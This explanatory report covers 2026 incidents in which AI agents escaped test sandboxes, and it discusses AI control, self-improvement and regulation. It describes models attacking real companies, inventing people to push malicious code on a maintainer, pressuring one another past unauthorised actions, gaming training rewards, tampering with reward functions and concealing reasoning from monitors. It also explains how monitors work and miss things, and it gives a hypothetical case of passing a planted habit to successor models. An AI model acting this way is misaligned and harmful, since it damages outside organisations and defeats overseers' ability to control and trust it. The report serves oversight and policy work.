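Anthropic's new rules for testers address both problems. Testers must check before each evaluation that the sandbox is sealed, and they should have the model look for a way out under close supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox. They must also confirm that each task is solvable. In the prompt, they should tell the model not to use the internet, rather than say that there is no internet, because a false description can lead the model to mistake real systems for simulated ones.

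Testers must also monitor each run as it happens. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reviews a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it also accepted the model's repeated claims to be in a simulation. A newer monitor that can block actions during a run reliably caught the same behaviour in tests.

Irregular told Reuters that it had fixed all known issues on its side (*Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known autonomous breakout by Google's AI*, 2026). Google said it had worked with its testing partner on changes to the process.

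### Access that AISI had granted

AISI's sandbox worked as configured. Its operators gave agents internet access so that the agents could download tools and work under the same conditions as a capable human attacker, and isolated them only from the institute's other systems. AISI's *Incident Report* found no attempt to break that isolation.

The agents nevertheless took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm, though it says several cases came close and that avoiding harm depended on people being alert.

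The incident resulted from both the permission for open internet access and the models' conduct. AISI had judged such access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. Its general security monitoring detected unusual traffic only after the agents had been active for days. Staff then stopped every run within an hour. AISI has since begun restricting which outside sites agents can reach, building monitoring that can block actions during a test, and requiring a justification for any internet access.

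Some runs also had a faulty prompt that made the task seem impossible without going beyond its intended scope. The faulty prompt can't fully explain the attacks, because agents sometimes behaved the same way with correct instructions. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic replayed the incident from one point in the record, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, while three other models did so between 0% and 13% of the time.

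### Why there is no failure rate

These reports show that isolation fails in practice, but they can't be used to calculate how often. Anthropic's first review found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. Those six include only cases in which a model found an opening and used it to break into something. Measuring the isolation's reliability would require knowing how many sandboxes were supposed to be sealed and how many of those were open.

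The first review also missed a set of runs that included the fourth incident. Anthropic later searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. Many of those records were unrelated to hacking, so dividing four incidents by 481 million would make isolation look far more reliable than the evidence justifies.

AISI's figures are easier to interpret, but they measure how often models misbehaved on one difficult task with open internet access, not how often a closed sandbox leaks. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of 35 (3%).

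One tester's error caused the cases at Anthropic, Meta and Google, so counting the affected companies is misleading too. The other two causes were OpenAI's package service and AISI's deliberate choice.

Some failures probably remain unknown. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by July had not noticed the intrusions. Google learned of its case in late July but disclosed it only after The Wall Street Journal asked, on the grounds that the model had done no damage and had stopped. Successes are even less visible, since developers rarely announce that a sandbox held. Anthropic was an exception. It checked recent tests run with its own sandbox tools and found no case of a model breaking out to reach forbidden outside resources. It also found that models had used configuration errors, but without compromising any outside system.

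### How close these systems were to self-improvement

None of these systems was air-gapped. OpenAI's sandboxes had a path to the internet through Artifactory, Irregular's were connected by mistake, and AISI's were connected on purpose. The incidents therefore don't show how well an air gap would contain a current model.

The published accounts also don't describe any of the models rewriting its own weights or harness. OpenAI's case came closest to self-improvement, because the message board worked as a memory that the company had not provided, and notes left in one run changed what agents did in others. Similarly, at AISI, an agent left public messages and reusable accounts that later agents found. A developer who locks the coding agent's official memory could easily overlook these unofficial memories. Any place where one run can write and a later run can read may serve as a memory, even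 a list of folder names.

OpenAI was also still training the research model while the first message board existed. Unauthorised communication between agents became more common over one of the training runs that contributed to the model. Erasing the messages did not undo any changes training had made to the model's weights, which may be why the agents built a new board so quickly. Restoring the files in Tallam's experiment likewise left effects of the original change elsewhere in the system.

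### Containing a changed goal and preventing the change

Even a perfect sandbox lets the coding agent rewrite its own instructions. If the agent's edits gradually prioritize passing tests over sound repairs, the sandbox can prevent it from attacking another company to get the answers, but can't stop the gate from accepting the edits.

OpenAI's training runs show that isolation can add to the problem. Some tasks needed files from the internet that the sandbox blocked, so an agent could succeed only by getting around the restriction. In other cases, agents explored their surroundings when their tools could not do the job. Some of these workarounds earned a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. Such probing became more frequent during a training run that contributed to the research model.

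A developer can avoid this pressure without opening the sandbox by removing tasks that need missing resources and by giving the agent credit for reporting that it is stuck. If a self-improving system invents its own tasks, someone would have to check continually whether they need resources the sandbox lacks.

To test the effect of bad training tasks, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real training environments in which cheating could earn a reward, then placed it in scenarios where another language model simulated the result of every action. The trained model tried to break out of its simulated sandbox, attacked simulated companies and was willing to tamper with its own reward function. The same model misbehaved less before this training. Containment was complete, since nothing the model did could affect a real system, but the training had already changed what it was willing to do for a high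 score.

The model seemed strongly motivated to get high scores across very different situations, which is closer to evidence of goal drift than a fall in refusals is. It is still behavioural evidence, though, and the researchers deliberately chose the faulty environments.

The Hugging Face incident may be another example. According to OpenAI, some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began to collect access and credentials that might be useful to the group. One noted that it had "diverged into swarm/auxiliary" work. Agents also adopted goals from each other's messages. In one case, an agent paused over an action it recognised as unauthorised, and another agent gave it a six-minute deadline and told it to go ahead. These changes happened within runs, and it isn't clear how many would have lasted. Anthropic, by contrast, found no sign in its own incidents of a goal beyond the assigned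 task.

Even perfect isolation contains a changed goal only while the agent and its work stay inside the sandbox. The effects of the change get out when staff install the coding agent's repairs, as they must for the work to be useful, and the changed goal itself gets out when the developer releases the new version to customers. The developer therefore has to inspect the repairs before staff install them and test the new version before releasing it.

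Isolation can still give people time to notice a change in a model before it does damage outside the sandbox. In February 2026, Anthropic saw signs that Mythos Preview was learning to game its training. The company discarded three days of training, returned to an earlier copy of the weights, and changed the training environments to keep the model from learning the same habits again.

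## Expert judgement: keeping self-improving systems inside the developer

Anthropic could roll back Mythos Preview's training without disrupting anyone else's work because the model had no customers yet. A developer could go further and permanently keep its strongest models only for its own work. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published by Axios in November, Mills (2026) reported that many employees of the two companies fear that unreleased models are too unsafe to release. Some of them are debating whether future models should stay internal, according to Daily Sabah's summary of the report, *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*.

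Most of the evidence on whether keeping self-improving systems inside the developer would be safer is the judgement of people who know the companies well. Many of them have a stake in the answer, and no proof or experiment settles the question.

### How much AI research AI now does

Developers use their strongest models to build the next ones. A laboratory that does this resembles a large self-improving system in which research agents do much of the meta agent's work and people still control the gate.

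In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the figure as one of three measures that other companies could publish. The figure is based on a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where people work without AI, to AL5, where AI works without people. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, AI at AL3 does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, the "leads" level, it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the measured work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

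At AL4, an engineer would ask the meta agent to reduce the number of the coding agent's repairs that are rejected, and the meta agent would find the cause, draft the new instruction and test it. At AL5, the meta agent would also choose the problem and install the change without asking anyone.

Anthropic built the index from internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that no standard method exists and that using AI to judge AI's work is risky. The index also measures shares of work, and one good idea from a person may contribute more to progress than many routine tasks.

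METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure Anthropic's progress in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its researchers spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

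That estimate is rough. In the main analysis, a combined benchmark score rose at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from other companies lowered the figure to 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI. If the rate has exactly doubled, progress without AI's contribution would be about 1.2 times as fast as before.

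### What staff say about their own work

Anthropic's employees report much larger effects on their own productivity.

| Who answered | Subject | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 130 employees on Anthropic's research teams, March 2026 | Output with Mythos Preview, compared with no AI | Median of about 4 times as much |
| Anthropic staff in informal Slack polls, October 2026 | Productivity with the most capable internal model, compared with no AI | About 12 times on average |
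| About 15 Anthropic employees whom METR interviewed, August to October 2026 | How AI affects research | Mostly by assisting people, with some signs of more autonomous work |

The March poll comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which says the true gain was probably somewhat lower. Staff answered the October polls with emoji reactions, and METR treated the results as very loose evidence. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised a staff survey in one of Anthropic's risk reports, partly for its sample size and how it framed the questions.

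Even accurate answers would not translate directly into faster progress. Suppose that a project consists half of people's work and half of waiting for training runs. If the people become 12 times as fast, the project takes

0.5 + 0.5/12 ≈ 0.54

of its original time, so it finishes about 1.8 times as fast. However fast the people become, they can never do better than twice as fast unless the waiting also gets shorter.

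Experts disagree about how large this effect is. Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take a productivity gain of about 40 times, roughly ten times the gain it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that speeding up the staff's work about fivefold would be enough. The March answer of "4 times" could therefore mean a small or a large acceleration, depending on which estimate is right.

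These polls show how useful employees find the models. They don't show how many employees think the models should stay inside the company.

### The case for internal use

If outsiders can't use a model, they can't ask it for malware, fine-tune it, or train a rival model on its answers. In the coding agent's permissions grid, the customers' row would be "none" throughout. Misuse would then require a dishonest employee, an intruder or a stolen copy. This is stricter than developers' existing access tiers, which depend on the developer correctly deciding which outsiders to trust.

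Keeping a model inside the developer also gives staff time to test it, compare it with earlier versions, and retrain or delete it before any customer depends on it. If no release is planned, staff don't face the pressure to finish testing that a release date creates.

Some of the benefits can still reach the public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped prove hundreds of other mathematical results. Mathematicians can check a proof without access to the model that found it. Most other work, including the coding agent's repairs, is harder to check, so publishing only the results is less reassuring in those cases.

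According to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, the companies are also considering a compromise in which they would offer limited access through products for businesses, science and mathematics without releasing a model's full abilities.

When a developer keeps a self-improving system internal, the people who lose most are those who would have used it for good purposes, such as defenders looking for flaws in their own software.

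### Why inside may be the riskier place

A model that does research inside the company that developed it often needs access to the training code, which a released model usually doesn't have. In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a paper from the research institute RAND, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) warn that such agents already have insider-level access to a laboratory's most sensitive code, data and models. Someone who compromised one could subtly influence later models.

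Suppose a research agent writes the scoring program for some of the next model's training tasks. An intruder has altered the agent's instructions, so the program gives a little extra credit to code that skips a security check. The next model learns this habit during training. It then helps write the training tasks for its own successor, so it can pass the habit on even if the intruder no longer has access.

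Sarma and colleagues describe a hypothetical case, although the planted tasks in the Hyperagents experiments worked in a similar way. A mistake in the scoring program, or an agent whose own goals had changed, could have the same effect as an intruder. None of these involves a customer, so keeping the model internal does not prevent them.

Internal-only use therefore removes most opportunities for misuse, but the system still has permission to change its successors, which makes goal drift across generations possible. Limits on the system itself have to address the remaining risks.

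Anthropic reports that in August 2026, about 30,000 of these agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. It says an automated monitor checked every action before it took effect. In a month, the monitor blocked over 21,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. A second monitor reads records afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people see about 50 of those.

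The low blocking rate could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses a lot. To find out which, Anthropic would need to plant known violations and count how many the monitor catches. At this scale, Anthropic also can't rely on human review to approve ordinary changes. *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged as of May 2026, and that a Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they are merged. Tested on past changes, that reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the company's website, which would have been a useful addition to human review but would still have missed most of the bugs.

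Extra testing time is also less useful if the model can mislead the testers. Axios's sources worried mainly that training with rewards can teach the unreleased models to game their tests and get around restrictions, and that the most advanced models increasingly conceal their reasoning or give explanations designed to satisfy the people monitoring them. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* quotes one researcher who told Axios that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

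Anthropic's spokesperson accepted the main argument against internal-only use, telling Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The company said it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage, and it delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to strengthen security. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. The July intrusion at Hugging Face supports the spokesperson's point, because the research model behind most of that activity had never been released.

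The employees' warnings deserve some weight because these people have seen models that outsiders haven't, and those who own shares have a financial reason to keep quiet. But the warnings come from more than two dozen anonymous sources rather than a survey. Worried people are more likely to talk to a reporter, and readers can't tell how many of their colleagues disagree. Even among the sources, some think the problems are fixable while others want training to stop.

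### The loss of outside scrutiny

Once a model is public, anyone can test it. AISI and CAISI could compare GLM-5.2 with other models without asking its developer for permission to publish the results. If a model stays internal, outsiders can learn only what the developer allows.

METR's assessment shows how limited an outside review can be even when the company cooperates. Its findings were based partly on three unreleased models that finished training between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR saw their benchmark scores but did not test the models itself or ask to. Anthropic refused a small number of METR's requests for data. It also had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could say where a redaction affected its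 conclusions, but not what the missing evidence was.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. The information that would let outsiders judge the risk might therefore also increase it. But Anthropic decides what to withhold, and it benefits commercially from withholding it.

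Anthropic's August risk report suggests that the difference between public and private versions can matter. The public version said that AI was speeding up research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version put the central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public wording was defensible, but it was more reassuring than the private figures.

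In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An outsider without access to the private data could not have raised this objection with much confidence.

Other arrangements give evaluators more freedom. For an earlier report, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and read the models' written reasoning. The companies decided which non-public evidence METR could disclose, but had no editorial control over the report. Anthropic also plans to place evaluators from several organisations inside the company, with access comparable to what its own risk assessment teams have.

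METR has interests of its own. It takes no payment for its evaluations, but NDTV reports in *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* that AI companies give it free access to models. It also depends on their goodwill for future assessments. Salvaggio (2026) notes in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that the assessment appeared two weeks before Anthropic's shares went on sale, when evidence of rapid progress might have attracted investors. The timing doesn't show that METR was wrong, and a finding that a company may be losing control of its pace would not obviously attract investors.

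Salvaggio's more substantial objection is that the benchmarks favour tasks with answers that a program can check, which is exactly the kind of task developers train models on. In an experiment he describes, agents received the research questions from unpublished papers and had to design and run their own studies. They managed the engineering, but they responded poorly to feedback and persisted with approaches that had clearly failed. Faster progress on benchmarks may therefore exaggerate how close AI is to directing research. This objection is less relevant to whether an agent could damage a successor, which requires only access and some coding skill.

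### Where to draw a line

Companies don't agree on what recursive self-improvement means. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, some count any use of AI to improve AI, while others reserve the term for a fully autonomous process. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, Jackson treats this as the first problem for any threshold. She asks how to tell routine AI development from true self-improvement, and which system configurations call for stronger safeguards.

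One possible threshold is how much AI speeds up progress. Anthropic's policy refers to "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", and before its share sale the company told investors that it might soon meet that definition. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks it already has, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Such a threshold is hard to measure. If it is set at a twofold speed-up and reasonable methods give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, a company can cross it without anyone being able to prove it. Experts' forecasts are not a reliable substitute, since the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

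Dean Ball's essay *Iron Makes Iron* (2026), published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, distinguishes weak recursion from strong recursion. In weak recursion, a technology helps people make more and better versions of it. This is normal in the history of technology. For example, ironworkers used iron tools to make more iron, and railways carried the materials for new railways. In strong recursion, a technology plans and carries out the development of its successor by itself, which Ball argues has never happened.

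Ball accepts that METR found good evidence of weak recursion, but he sees almost no evidence of strong recursion. The finding concerns well-specified tasks, and he suspects that people usually specify them. He also points out that METR ruled out growth in training compute as an explanation for the acceleration, but research agents run on inference compute, a separate supply that developers have expanded enormously. Part of the acceleration may therefore depend on how much a company can spend on running its models.

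Ball thinks people must keep practical control of AI development and supports laws to ensure it. He also favours outside evaluators inside the largest companies, public reports of loss-of-control incidents, strong cybersecurity and safety audits. But he opposes a ban on using AI to improve AI, partly because developers also need AI for monitoring and safety research. Ball now works at OpenAI, which has made an automated AI researcher one of its goals, though he writes in a personal capacity. OpenAI says it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely.

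The distinction is useful for forecasting but a poor guide to access. The research agent that wrote the faulty scoring program was doing a well-specified task for a human supervisor, which is weak recursion by Ball's definition. A threshold based on permissions would be more practical, because staff can look up permissions in a configuration file but can only estimate a speed-up. A developer could require stronger safeguards once an agent is allowed to change a successor's training data, evaluator or monitoring without a person approving each change.

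### What the law requires

The Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves, and the clearest legal duties come from elsewhere.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market or into service. Its rules for general-purpose models apply to providers who place them on the EU market. A developer can therefore argue that a model it never sells remains exempt, even if it uses thousands of copies in its daily work.

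Two parts of the act's text cast doubt on this. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and an introductory passage says that general-purpose models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations, though such passages guide interpretation and do not create duties by themselves. The dispute is harder to settle in the cases where models left their tests and entered real companies' systems. The developers can call that work laboratory research because they had planned simulations, but it had real effects.

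California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework that covers catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must also send the state's emergency services office summaries of their assessments of those risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set.

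This gives the state some information about models that the public never sees, and the public can't obtain the summaries through a records request. The law does not require a developer to get permission before using a model internally, or limit what a research agent may change. It also does not require a developer to let outsiders test an internal model, so the kind of access Anthropic has promised its embedded evaluators remains voluntary there.
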